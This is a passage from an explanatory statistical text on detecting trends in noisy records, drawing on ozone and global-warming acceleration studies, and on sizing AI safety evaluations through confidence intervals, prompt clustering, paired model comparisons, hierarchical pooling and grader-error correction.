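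Planners also need values for $\sigma$ and $\varphi$ before the monitoring has supplied them. A few years of data are enough to estimate $\sigma$ fairly well, but estimating $\varphi$ takes considerably longer. At Tateno in Japan, ozone readings had a $\varphi$ of 0.32, which implied that detecting a trend of 0.3% a year would take 13.6 years. If that $\varphi$ had been estimated from only two years of readings, the 95% range for the detection time would be 9 to 20 years. Five years of readings would narrow it to about 11 to 17 years.

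### The weekly version

A developer who tracks a model's rate of misbehaviour is more likely to have one figure per week than one per month for twenty years. The formula needs a small change for this, because it has a hidden dependence on monthly data. The slope of a line through $n$ evenly spaced points, one per unit of time, has a variance of about $12\sigma^2/n^3$ when the noise is independent. With twelve points per unit of time, as in monthly data measured in years, the variance is twelve times smaller and the 12 cancels. With one point per week and time measured in weeks, the 12 stays, and its square root goes into the bracket:

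$$n^*_{\text{weeks}} = \left[\sqrt{12}\;\frac{3.3\,\sigma}{|\omega|}\sqrt{\frac{1+\varphi}{1-\varphi}}\;\right]^{2/3}$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that the weekly rate has a standard deviation of 10% of its mean and a week-to-week correlation of 0.5, and that it rises by 1% of the mean each week. The bracket is $3.46 \times 33 \times 1.73$, or 198, so the trend takes 34 weeks to detect. (The exact variance gives 32, because the approximation slightly overestimates the time needed when records are short.) A rate that started at 50 incidents per 100,000 conversations would have reached about 67 after 34 weeks. A trend of 2% a week would take 21 weeks to detect, and one of 0.5% would take 54.

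Many models will not stay in service unchanged for that long. If a developer replaces or retunes a model every few months, even careful counting may never detect a drift of 1% a week within one version.

The noise in this calculation includes counting error. At 50 incidents per 100,000 conversations, a developer who grades 200,000 conversations a week has a counting error of 10% of the mean even if the true rate is constant, so the illustration requires grading more than 200,000 a week. Grading 50,000 a week would double the counting error to 20%. Detecting the 1% trend would then take 37 weeks, even if the weeks were independent and there were no other source of variation.

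The correlation is as hard to estimate from weekly figures as from monthly ones. If the developer's value of 0.5 came from twelve weekly figures, the method that Weatherhead and colleagues used for Tateno would give a wait of 17 to 66 weeks. That range is rough, because the method relies on an approximation meant for longer records.

### A new instrument in the middle of the record

Over the decades that such trends require, stations replace instruments, recalibrate them or move them. Any of these can cause a level shift, a sudden lasting jump in the readings. An analyst who knows when the jump happened, but not how large it was, has to estimate its size from the same data as the trend. This is costly because a jump and a slope can each account for part of the same rise. If a fraction $\tau$ of the record comes before the jump, the standard error of the trend grows by a factor of about

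$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-3\tau(1-\tau)}}$$

A jump halfway through the record is the worst case and doubles the standard error of the trend estimate. Detection time is proportional to the 2/3 power of that error, so detecting the trend takes 1.59 times as long. For one typical set of ultraviolet readings and a trend of 1% a year, Weatherhead and colleagues calculate that detection takes 12 years without a jump, 16 with a jump a quarter of the way through, and 19 with a jump in the middle.

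Ignoring a jump is usually worse than accepting the extra years of records needed to estimate it. With independent noise, ignoring a jump of size $\delta$ at the midpoint adds a false trend of $1.5\,\delta/n$. The ultraviolet record from Albuquerque seemed to show a decline of 0.85% a year, four times its standard error. Once Weatherhead and colleagues allowed for a drop of about 9% in September 1986, the estimated trend became a rise of 0.1% a year, with a standard error of 0.3%. Allowing for jumps also removed clear downward trends in ozone at Huancayo in Peru and in upper-air temperature at Hao in the South Pacific.

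If a new grader that counts 10% more incidents starts in week 17 of 34, that change alone makes the misbehaviour rate appear to rise by about 0.4% a week. Allowing for a jump of unknown size when estimating the trend would extend the wait in the illustration from 34 weeks to 54.

A station can avoid most of the delay by running the old and new instruments side by side for a while to measure the jump separately. For a ten-year record with $\varphi = 0.5$ and a jump in the middle, the trend's standard error is 1.8 times what it would be without a jump. If the side-by-side comparison measures the jump to within a third of the random part of one month's noise, the factor falls to 1.2. A developer who changes graders can measure the jump by relabelling old conversations with the new grader. But if the jump comes from an update to the model itself, it is a real change in behaviour, and the developer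 would want to report it.

### The "pause" after 1998

The best-known argument over a record that was too short was about global temperature. The year 1998 was exceptionally warm because of a strong El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific that raises global temperatures for about a year. Little warming was apparent over the following decade, so some people concluded that global warming had paused.

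Santer, Mears and colleagues (2011), in *Separating signal and noise in atmospheric temperature changes*, fitted a straight line to every ten-year stretch of satellite measurements of lower-atmosphere temperatures from 1979 to 2010, starting a new stretch each month. In one version of the data, the 265 trends ranged from a cooling of 0.05 °C per decade to a warming of 0.44 °C per decade. When they used twenty-year stretches instead, every trend showed warming, between 0.15 and 0.25 °C per decade.

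Santer and colleagues used 22 climate models, run without human influences, volcanoes or changes in the sun, to estimate how large a trend could arise by chance. They divided the average observed trend by the standard deviation of the trends in these simulations. The ratio was about 1 for ten-year trends and more than 3.9 for 32-year trends. The average observed trend changed little with the length of the period, so the ratio rose mainly because the standard deviation fell by a factor of more than four. For periods longer than 17 years, the observed trend consistently exceeded 95% of those in the simulations. They concluded that it takes at least 17 years of records to identify human effects on the temperature of this layer.

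The small trends after 1998 were therefore not unusual. In simulations that included rising greenhouse gases, more than 10% of ten-year trends were even smaller. The period also happened to begin with a large El Niño and end with several La Niñas, its cool counterpart, which lowered the trend. Santer and colleagues point out that there can be underlying warming even when a ten-year trend does not stand out from the noise.

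Later work agreed. *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet* (Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2024) reviews several studies that looked for a change in the warming rate around 1998 and found none. One of them fixed the date at 1998 instead of searching for one, which makes a change easier to detect, and still could not distinguish the trends before and after.

The figure of 17 years uses climate models to estimate the size of the noise, because 32 years of satellite data contain too few slow fluctuations to measure them well. On timescales of 5 to 20 years, where Santer and colleagues could compare the two, the models varied slightly more than the real atmosphere. Beaulieu and colleagues estimate that surface temperature in one widely used record has risen by 0.02 °C a year since 1970, with a yearly noise of about 0.1 °C and a correlation of only 0.09. With these estimates,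 the formula for one value per unit of time gives a similar length, about 15 years.

Both figures are for detecting that the world is warming at all. An increase in the rate of warming is a smaller change, and only records from after it begins contain evidence of it.

### Looking for a surge

By 2023, then the warmest year on record, the public argument had reversed, and people were asking whether warming had sped up. Beaulieu and colleagues searched four records of global surface temperature for changepoints, which are dates when the trend changes. The records came from NASA, NOAA (the US weather and ocean agency), Berkeley Earth (a research group), and the British collaboration that publishes HadCRUT. NASA's record began in 1880 and the other three in 1850.

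Beaulieu and colleagues fitted straight lines to the yearly temperatures, trying different numbers of changepoints at every possible date. Adding a changepoint always improves the fit a little, so their method keeps one only if the improvement is larger than a set penalty. The method also allows the noise in each year to depend on the year before. They ran one version in which successive lines had to meet and another in which the temperature could jump between them. Both versions found only one changepoint in each record, between 1967 and 1973 in the first version and in 1963 in the second.

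The result depended on allowing for autocorrelation. When Beaulieu and colleagues treated the years as independent, they detected several more changes after 1970, including an acceleration in 2012. But the noise left over from that fit was strongly correlated from year to year, so the years were not independent.

They also tested for a surge directly, using HadCRUT from 1970 to 2023. The contrast was largest between two fitted lines that met in 2012, with warming of 0.019 °C a year before and 0.029 °C a year after, an increase of 53%. The difference was 1.53 times its standard error of 0.0065 °C a year.

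If a scientist had picked 2012 in advance for reasons independent of the data, the difference in warming rates would have needed to exceed 2.0 standard errors. But the date came from searching the same data for the largest difference, and even a record with a steady trend will show a sizeable difference somewhere. Beaulieu and colleagues simulated 100,000 records with a steady trend and realistic noise, and searched each one in the same way. The largest difference exceeded 3.1 standard errors in 5% of them, so they used that as the threshold. The warming rate after 2012 would have had to be more than double the earlier rate to reach it.

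The same distinction applies to a chart of a model's weekly misbehaviour. A developer who asks whether the trend changed on the date of a software update can use the lower threshold. Someone who scans the chart and picks the week where the line seems to bend needs the higher one. (Alarms that watch live data face a further problem, because they repeat the test every week.)

Beaulieu and colleagues then calculated how large a surge would have to be for the test to detect it. If the surge began in 2010, the estimated warming rate would need to rise by 84% to be significant in data up to 2024, by 58% in data up to 2030, and by 39% in data up to 2040. If it began in 2015, leaving only nine years of data after it, the rate would need to rise by 133% to be significant in data up to 2024.

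These percentages are the smallest *estimated* increases that would pass the test, so they are less demanding than the 90% standard in the formula for trends. If the true increase were exactly that size, the estimate would fall short about half the time. A real increase of 53% in 2012 would therefore more likely than not have gone undetected by this test in 2023. Beaulieu and colleagues write that it would be "somewhat naive to categorically conclude that no surge has occurred".

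### Removing the noise with a known cause

Waiting until 2040 is one way to get a clearer answer. Another, which Beaulieu and colleagues mention, is to reduce the noise by accounting for El Niño. In *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly*, Foster and Rahmstorf (2026) did this for the same four records and a fifth, the European weather centre's ERA5, all up to 2024.

Foster and Rahmstorf removed the effects of El Niño and La Niña, volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun. Scientists measure each of these independently of global temperature, using an index of Pacific surface temperatures, the amount of volcanic haze in the air and the number of sunspots. Foster and Rahmstorf first drew a smooth curve through the monthly temperatures from 1950 to 2024, using about 20 years of data around each point. They then estimated how far each influence moved temperature from the curve, and after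 how many months. They subtracted these responses, drew a new curve through the adjusted data and estimated the responses again. After four repetitions, the adjustments had settled to within 0.01 °C.

The changepoint test of Beaulieu and colleagues again did not reach 95% confidence on the raw data, even with the record warmth of 2024 included. But it detected a changepoint in 2013 or 2014 with more than 99% confidence in all five records once the data were adjusted. Foster and Rahmstorf also compared a straight line with a steadily steepening curve, using a more complicated description of the noise. This comparison showed acceleration with more than 98% confidence in the adjusted data, but less than 95% in the raw data.

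The adjusted records warmed by 0.34 to 0.42 °C per decade after the changepoint, compared with about 0.2 °C per decade before it. Foster and Rahmstorf say the acceleration began around 2015.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because the same test on the raw temperatures gave the same answer in both. The result changed with the amount of noise left in the series. In the formula for a simple trend, halving the noise shortens the wait by 37%, which would reduce the wait in the earlier illustration from 34 weeks to 21.

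A developer can often remove noise in a similar way. In the earlier invented example, a model's overall rate of false references nearly doubled when exams increased the share of homework conversations. If the developer records the topic of each conversation, they can calculate what the rate would have been with a constant mix of topics. This removes the seasonal swing and makes a real change in the model easier to see. But the adjusted rate no longer describes what users met that week, so it is better for detecting drift than for stating typical behaviour.

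### Objections to the adjustment

An adjustment can also introduce errors. Foster and Rahmstorf call theirs "approximate and imperfect" and acknowledge that it may leave some of El Niño's effect in the 2023 and 2024 data. Without those two years, the changepoint still reached 95% confidence in the NASA and NOAA records but not in the other three. This result is hard to interpret, because dropping the two years also removes about a fifth of the data after the changepoint, which would weaken the evidence for a real acceleration too.

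Lenssen (2026), in *How robust is our accelerometer?*, a commentary on a blog run by climate scientists, considers the methods generally sound but makes the more basic objection that the tests treat the adjusted temperatures as if they were measurements. The tests leave out the uncertainty about how much warmth El Niño contributed in a given year, so their confidence levels are probably too high. Lenssen does not estimate by how much.

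Lenssen also compares the result with climate models. On average, warming in their simulations accelerated from 0.18 °C per decade in 2000–2012 to 0.30 °C per decade in 2013–2025. But individual simulations varied so much that the trends for the two periods overlapped. Two 13-year periods may therefore be too short to show an acceleration, even in simulations where it is real.

Other scientists questioned the size of the increase or its existence. Tandon (2026) collected their reactions for Carbon Brief in *Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015, reveals study*. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather called removing El Niño's effect from the data "more of an art than a science" and doubted that the underlying rate had reached 0.35 °C per decade. An annual review of climate indicators had put it at 0.27 °C. Michael Mann of the University of Pennsylvania saw no evidence of acceleration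 in the past ten years and attributed the recent temperature spikes to El Niño. The adjusted data are evidence against Mann's explanation, but only to the extent that the adjustment removed El Niño's effect.

Foster and Rahmstorf describe an earlier study, by Richardson in 2022, that supports some caution. Richardson adjusted temperatures for 1980–2020 in much the same way and found significant acceleration in four of five records, but called it premature to claim acceleration because results from climate models suggested that the standard margins of error were too narrow. Richardson estimated that acceleration could be reliably detected only from about 2026.

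### What later tests found

Triacca and Pasini (2026), in *Recent Structural Breaks in Global Temperature Series*, objected to how Foster and Rahmstorf handled autocorrelation. In the monthly data, the noise model Foster and Rahmstorf used for the steepening curve left some correlations unaccounted for, including some between the same months of different years. Leftover correlation can create false changepoints. The objection applies less to the changepoint test, which Foster and Rahmstorf ran on annual averages, where a monthly pattern mostly disappears.

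Triacca and Pasini repeated the analysis with a seasonal noise model and another standard test for a change at an unknown date. They found almost the same changepoints in the adjusted records, with p-values of 0.004 or less. (A p-value is the probability that a steady trend with the same kind of noise would produce a contrast at least this large.) In the raw records, the p-values ranged from 0.04 for NOAA to 0.29 for HadCRUT. Because Triacca and Pasini took the adjusted temperatures from Foster and Rahmstorf, their work supports the treatment of autocorrelation but does not address Lenssen's objection.

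By contrast, *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (2026), a statistical paper that uses global temperature as an example, allowed for correlation between years and found too little evidence of any increase in the warming rate after 1974. This agrees with the other results for temperature records from which the effect of El Niño has not been removed.

The most recent analysis, *How not to detect warming acceleration* (Hausfather, 2026), applied the changepoint test to raw temperatures up to the end of 2025. For the average of six records, the p-value was 0.06, just above the usual limit of 0.05. Hausfather then put El Niño, volcanoes and the sun into the same statistical model as the changepoint, and the p-value fell below 0.001. Estimating everything together partly answers Lenssen's objection, because the test now accounts for uncertainty about the strength of each influence, but it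 does not help if the index is a poor measure of El Niño.

| Analysis | Data up to | Raw temperatures | Allowing for natural influences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaulieu and colleagues | 2023 | Not significant in any of four records | Not tested |
| Foster and Rahmstorf | 2024 | Below 95% confidence | Above 99% confidence in all five records |
| Triacca and Pasini | 2024 | p = 0.04 to 0.29 | p = 0.004 or less in all five records |
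| Hausfather | 2025 | p = 0.02 to 0.13; 0.06 for the average | p below 0.001 |

*Tests for a change in the rate of global warming at an unknown date after 1970.*

The raw p-value of 0.06 is a poor reason to say that warming has not accelerated. It differs little from a p-value of 0.04, and the individual records fall on both sides of the significance threshold even though they measure the same planet. Hausfather thinks that warming has sped up, partly because the air pollution that used to cool the planet has declined while greenhouse gas emissions remain near record levels.

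Hausfather mainly discusses a 2026 paper by Jin and Pu, which reported a significant doubling of the warming rate without removing any natural influences. Jin and Pu tried every dividing year from 1980 to 2015, chose the one with the greatest contrast, and then apparently tested it as though they had picked it in advance. They also fitted separate lines to the two periods without requiring the lines to meet. The recent line started 0.11 °C below the end of the earlier one, which made it steeper. On Hausfather's data, the recent rate is 0.41 °C per decade with separate lines and 0.32 °C per decade with a continuous line that bends in 2010.

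To measure the effect of these choices, Hausfather generated 5,000 artificial records that warmed at a steady 0.20 °C per decade, with noise like that of the real climate. The procedure found a significant acceleration in 22% to 34% of them, depending on how it compared the two trends, whereas a sound test would have found one in 5%. In 2017, Rahmstorf, Foster and a colleague had warned about the same two mistakes, which were then leading to claims that warming had slowed after 1998.

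An average over the whole world can also hide a change that is already clear in part of it. *Spatial emergence of acceleration in global warming* (2026) looked for acceleration in separate regions, using data up to early 2026, and found that it became detectable earlier in some regions, particularly at high latitudes, than in the global mean. A model's misbehaviour might likewise rise among users of one tool long before the overall rate changes. But a developer who checks fifty groups of users is searching for the largest change, as Jin and Pu did with years, and so needs a higher threshold for detecting a change in any one group.

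Even when a test detects a change, the new rate may remain uncertain. Foster and Rahmstorf's steepening curve puts current warming at 0.25 to 0.29 °C per decade, well below the figure from the line with a bend. Both fit the adjusted data significantly better than a straight line does. Foster and Rahmstorf prefer the bend because it agrees better with trends fitted to successive ten-year periods. The test also doesn't establish that the faster warming will continue. Beaulieu told Carbon Brief that it "may prove temporary" and that several more years of monitoring would be needed to find out.

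## How many prompts and repeated runs a safety test needs

Before release, a developer can test a model on as many prompts as the budget allows and can send it the same prompt many times. Such a test may take only hours, so slow drift in the model's behaviour hardly matters. The precision of the result depends on how many prompts the tester uses, how closely the prompts are related, and how many times the model answers each one. In this section, an observation is one graded answer to one prompt.

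Suppose a developer writes 300 prompts that might lead a model to give dangerous medical advice, runs each once, and finds 6 failures. Many published tests would report only the 2% failure rate. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and found that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The omission seems to have persisted, since *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for analysing benchmark results, criticises the literature for largely reporting scores without error bars.

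### Four intervals for six failures

The standard error for 6 failures in 300 is 0.81 percentage points, so the usual 95% interval runs from 0.42% to 3.58%. This method is called the normal approximation because it assumes that the error follows a bell curve. Three other methods give noticeably different intervals.

| Method | 95% interval for the failure rate |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.42% to 3.58% |
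| Wilson | 0.92% to 4.29% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.74% to 4.30% |
| Jeffreys | 0.84% to 4.08% |

*Six failures in 300 independent prompts.*

Both limits of the normal interval are too low. The interval should exclude a higher rate only if that rate would produce six or fewer failures less than 2.5% of the time. At the upper limit of 3.58%, six or fewer failures would occur about 8.5% of the time, so that limit should be higher. At the lower limit of 0.42%, six or more failures would occur only about 0.2% of the time, so that limit should be higher too.

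This happens because the normal approximation calculates the standard error once, at the observed rate of 2%, and uses it in both directions. In fact, the scatter depends on the true rate. It would be 0.57 points if the true rate were 1% and 1.13 points if it were 4%. Wilson's method gives each candidate rate its own standard error and keeps all the candidates that lie within 1.96 of them from the observed rate. With $\hat{p}$ for the observed rate and $z = 1.96$, the result is

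$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

The centre of this interval is 2.6% rather than 2%.

Clopper and Pearson's method uses exact coin-toss probabilities instead of the bell curve. The upper limit of its interval is the failure rate at which six or fewer failures have a 2.5% chance, and the lower limit is the rate at which six or more do. The interval is guaranteed to contain the true rate at least 95% of the time. Because failures come in whole numbers, it usually contains the true rate more often than that, and is wider than necessary.

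The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian. It starts from a prior, a distribution that describes which failure rates seemed plausible before the test, and updates it with the results. The Jeffreys prior in effect adds half a failure and half a success to the data. The interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the updated distribution, Beta(6.5, 294.5). A flat prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible, adds one failure and one success and gives an interval of 0.94% to 4.29%.

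With ten times as much data, the choice of method hardly matters. For 60 failures in 3,000 prompts, the normal interval is 1.50% to 2.50%, and the Wilson interval is 1.56% to 2.57%.

### Where the normal approximation breaks down

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 small tests to measure how often different kinds of 95% interval contain the true accuracy. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1 and, for each, generated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). Intervals based on the normal approximation, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies, contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time even with 100 questions. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, also did poorly. Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals with a flat prior came close to 95% at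 every size, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend either.

Those figures are averages over all accuracies, whereas safety testers mostly care about low failure rates. For a true failure rate of 2% and 300 prompts, an exact calculation shows that the normal interval contains the true rate 93.2% of the time. When the interval misses, it usually makes the model look too safe, because it lies entirely below the true rate 6.0% of the time and entirely above it only 0.8% of the time.

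For rare behaviour, the number of failures is a better guide than the number of prompts to whether the normal interval is reliable. A condition that Bowyer and colleagues give implies that the interval extends below zero when there are one to three failures, however many prompts the tester used. With no failures, its width is zero.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the normal approximation for tests with many questions. Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works with thousands of questions, and they deliberately do not name a cut-off. Wilson's formula is as easy to compute, so there is little reason to use a less accurate one for a count as low as six.

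### New prompts or more runs

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can fail a prompt once and pass it the next time. Each prompt therefore has its own probability of failure. Miller splits the variance of a test result into a part that comes from differences between prompts and a part that comes from different answers to the same prompt. If a tester runs each of $n$ prompts $K$ times,

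$$\text{variance of the estimated rate} = \frac{\text{between} + \text{within}/K}{n}$$

"Between" is the variance of the prompts' failure probabilities. "Within" is the average of $x(1-x)$, where $x$ is one prompt's failure probability. For a 2% failure rate, the two add up to $0.02 \times 0.98 = 0.0196$, but either can make up any share of that total. If every prompt has the same 2% chance of failure, all of the variance is within prompts. If 2% of prompts always fail and the rest never do, all of it is between prompts, and running the same prompt again adds no information.

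| Share of variance between prompts | 300 prompts, 1 run each | 300 prompts, 5 runs each | 1,500 prompts, 1 run each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Half | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| All | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.36 |

*Standard error in percentage points for a failure rate of 2%.*

For the same number of answers, new prompts are never worse than repeated runs. Repeats make sense when prompts are expensive, for example because an expert has to write each one. Minimising the variance for a fixed budget gives

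$$K_{\text{best}} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{within}}{\text{between}} \times \frac{\text{cost of a new prompt}}{\text{cost of a run}}}$$

If the variance between prompts equals the variance within them, and a new prompt costs nine times as much as a run, including grading, the tester should run each prompt three times. If the variance between prompts is nine times the variance within them, one run per prompt is best at the same cost ratio.

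Rerunning the prompts that failed takes few extra runs and gives an estimate of $\rho$, the share of variance that lies between prompts. On average, a prompt that has failed once will fail again with probability $p + \rho(1-p)$, where $p$ is the overall failure rate. If the six failed prompts fail again about half the time, roughly half of the variance lies between prompts. Six prompts give only a rough estimate, but it is enough to tell whether repeats add almost no information.

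Published measurements differ on whether noise in test results comes mainly from the choice of questions or from variation between repeated answers to the same question. For *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) ran several models ten times per task on GAIA, a test of practical tasks for AI agents. On most tasks, the models either passed every time or failed every time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that repeated answers typically added more noise than the choice of questions. On one mathematics test, the standard error from the questions was usually less than half the standard error from repeated answers.

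The two results are compatible, because Wang measured the noise in the difference between two models on the same questions. Hard questions tend to be hard for both models, so much of the variation between questions cancels, but it remains when a developer states one model's failure rate. Wang also notes that all the data come from tests of correctness, so the pattern may not hold for safety tests.

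Testers can underestimate the standard error if they treat repeated runs of the same prompt as independent. If a tester runs 300 prompts ten times each and finds 60 failures in 3,000 answers, the simple formula gives a standard error of 0.26 points. If half of the variance lies between prompts, the correct figure is 0.60 points. Miller recommends averaging the answers to each prompt and calculating the standard error from those averages.

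Miller advises against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, just to reduce noise. In one of Miller's examples, a temperature of zero removes all the variation between repeated answers but triples the variance between questions. In another, it also shifts the expected score from 67% to 75%. Such a shift could hide rare failures entirely. A model that gives a dangerous answer to every prompt 2% of the time might never give one at a temperature of zero, because it would nearly always choose the likelier, safe answer. Users would still see the failures at the model's normal temperature.

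### Related prompts

Test writers often produce many prompts by rewording a few scenarios. Suppose the 300 prompts are 30 scenarios with ten wordings each. If one wording of a scenario causes a failure, the others probably will too, so the prompts are not independent. Conversations from the same week have the same problem because they share that week's conditions.

Clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences, allow for it. Let $s$ be 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and let $\bar{s}$ be the overall failure rate. The formula adds up the deviations within each scenario before squaring them:

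$$\text{clustered standard error} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{\text{scenarios}}\Big(\sum_{\text{prompts in scenario}} (s - \bar{s})\Big)^2}$$

Six failures in 300 prompts across 30 scenarios average 0.2 failures per scenario. If the failures come from six different scenarios, the squared sum is $0.8^2$ for each of those six and $0.2^2$ for each of the other 24, and the standard error is 0.73 points. If all six come from one scenario, its sum is 5.8 and the standard error is 1.97 points. The simple formula gives 0.81 points in both cases.

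Miller calculated clustered standard errors for Anthropic's models on three public tests. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the clustered standard error was three times the simple one.

| Test | Questions | Groups of related questions | Clustered error ÷ simple error | Independent questions with the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 | about 1,000 |
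| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 problems in several languages | 1.88 | about 700 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

*Error ratios from Miller. The last column divides the number of questions by the square of the ratio.*

Clustered standard errors need a fair number of groups to be reliable. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, they still gave intervals that missed the true value too often in small tests. Only a Bayesian model that gave each group its own success rate had the right coverage at every test size. When all the failures come from one scenario, no formula can reliably estimate how often other scenarios of that kind would cause failures, and the best remedy is to write more scenarios.

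### Telling two models apart

Developers often want to know whether a new model fails less often than the old one. If testers use different prompts for each model, the variances of the two estimates add up. If they use the same prompts, the variance of the difference is

$$\text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A,B)$$

The covariance between the two models' results is positive when the same prompts tend to make both models fail, so pairing the results by prompt makes the comparison more precise without extra runs.

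Suppose the old model fails 12 of the 300 prompts and the new one fails 6, 5 of which the old model also failed. The failure rates differ by 2 percentage points. Treating the results as unrelated gives a standard error of 1.39 points, so the difference is 1.4 standard errors. The paired calculation gives a standard error of 0.94 points, so the difference is 2.1 standard errors, which passes the usual threshold of 1.96.

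But the normal approximation is again unreliable because there are so few failures. The models differ on only eight prompts, seven favouring the new model and one the old. If the models were equally safe, each of these prompts would be like a fair coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would occur 7% of the time. The evidence is therefore weaker than a difference of 2.1 standard errors would normally imply.

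Wang shows how much pairing can help when successes and failures are both common. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, a difference between two typical models must reach 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison with one answer per question. Pairing reduces this threshold to 8 points, and averaging over repeated answers as well reduces it to between 2 and 4.

A tester can also work out in advance how many prompts a comparison needs. For separate sets of independent prompts, with one run each, the number per model is

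$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the two parts of the 3.3 in the trend formula, but for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) instead of 90%. For failure rates of 1% and 2%, the bracket is $0.0099 + 0.0196 = 0.0295$ and the squared difference is 0.0001, so telling the two rates apart requires an $n$ of about 2,300.

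With only 300 prompts per model, the chance of detecting an increase in the failure rate from 1% to 2% is about 17%. For a test of that size to detect an increase from 1% reliably, the new model's rate would have to be nearly 5%. A developer who found no significant difference would therefore learn very little about whether the new model fails twice as often.

| Failure rates to tell apart | Independent prompts per model |
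|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | about 200 |
| 5% and 10% | about 430 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | about 23,500 |
| 0.05% and 0.1% | about 47,000 |

*For 80% power and a 5% risk of a false alarm.*

When failures are rare, detecting that one model fails twice as often as another always requires enough prompts to produce about 23 failures from the safer model and 47 from the other. Halving the failure rates therefore doubles the number of prompts needed. If the safer model failed at the rate in the earlier monitoring example, 50 per 100,000, a test would need about 47,000 prompts per model, even if it reproduced real use perfectly.

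Using the same prompts for both models can lower these numbers considerably. About 780 shared prompts are enough if every prompt that makes the 1% model fail also makes the 2% model fail, but sharing prompts hardly helps if the two models' failures are unrelated. Testing several wordings of each scenario raises the numbers when the results are correlated. With ten wordings per scenario and a correlation of 0.3 between wordings, the variance is multiplied by $1 + 9 \times 0.3 = 3.7$, and the required number of prompts rises from 2,300 to about 8,600.

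### Pooling related tests

A safety test usually covers several kinds of behaviour, with few prompts for each. Suppose the 300 prompts cover five medical topics, with 60 prompts each, and the failures number 0, 0, 1, 1 and 4. The failure rates by topic are then 0%, 0%, 1.7%, 1.7% and 6.7%. Sixty prompts are too few to show that the first two topics are perfectly safe, or to estimate the 6.7% reliably. Treating all 300 prompts as one test gives 2% for every topic, which ignores any real differences between topics.

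A hierarchical Bayesian model lies between these extremes. It treats the topics' true rates as draws from a shared distribution, and estimates that distribution and the individual rates together. Each topic's estimate moves towards the overall average, an effect called shrinkage, and it moves further when the topic has few prompts or when the topics seem alike. If the fitted distribution has the same effect as adding 100 prompts at the average rate to each topic, the estimates become 1.25%, 1.25%, 1.9%, 1.9% and 3.75%.

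Luettgau and colleagues developed their framework partly because running an AI agent on a single task can cost hundreds of dollars, so some tests have fewer than 20 results per group. In one demonstration, they compared GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two coding tests and two reading tests. The hierarchical estimates were close to the simple averages, as expected with 257 to 3,498 questions per test. On most tasks in the GAIA data, an AI model either passed every run or failed every run, and a statistical model that gave each task its own success rate fitted the data better than one that did not.

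Luettgau and colleagues' other demonstration shows that the overall score depends on how one weights the parts of a test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reading questions. The average over all questions is 78%, because most of them were about reading, while the hierarchical model estimates overall performance at about 66%, midway between the two scores. The researchers regard the simple average as an overestimate. But either figure describes typical behaviour only if users divide their requests between coding and reading in the proportions it assumes. To estimate typical behaviour, the developer should weight each part by its share of real use.

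Shrinkage can also be a poor fit for safety, because the topic with four failures might be more dangerous than the others, and pooling lowers its estimate from 6.7% to 3.75%. A developer can reasonably use the pooled figure as the best single guess and still write more prompts on that topic because of the four failures.

Luettgau and colleagues propose concluding that two models perform equally well if one's interval lies wholly inside the other's. This rule needs similar care. Suppose the old model fails 45 of 3,000 prompts, giving an interval of about 1.1% to 2.0%, and the new model fails 6 of 300, giving an interval of about 0.9% to 4.3%. The first interval lies inside the second only because the new model was tested on fewer prompts, and the new model's true failure rate might be double the old one's.

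### When the grader is wrong

All of these calculations assume that someone has labelled each answer correctly. In large tests, the grader is often another language model, which makes mistakes. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures that it catches, and its false-positive rate is the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly flags. If the true failure rate is $\theta$, the share of answers that it flags is

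$$\text{flagged} = \text{sensitivity} \times \theta + \text{false-positive rate} \times (1-\theta)$$

When failures are rare, false flags can make up much of the count, as in the earlier monitoring example. Suppose a grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of acceptable answers. If the model fails 1% of the time, the grader flags 2.9% of answers, and about two-thirds of those flags are wrong.

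The standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, solves that equation for $\theta$. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes it for failure rates as

$$\theta = \frac{\text{flagged} - \text{false-positive rate}}{\text{sensitivity} - \text{false-positive rate}}$$

If the six failures in 300 are flags from a grader with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate, the corrected failure rate is $0.01/0.89$, or 1.1%. If the false-positive rate were 2%, the corrected rate would be zero.

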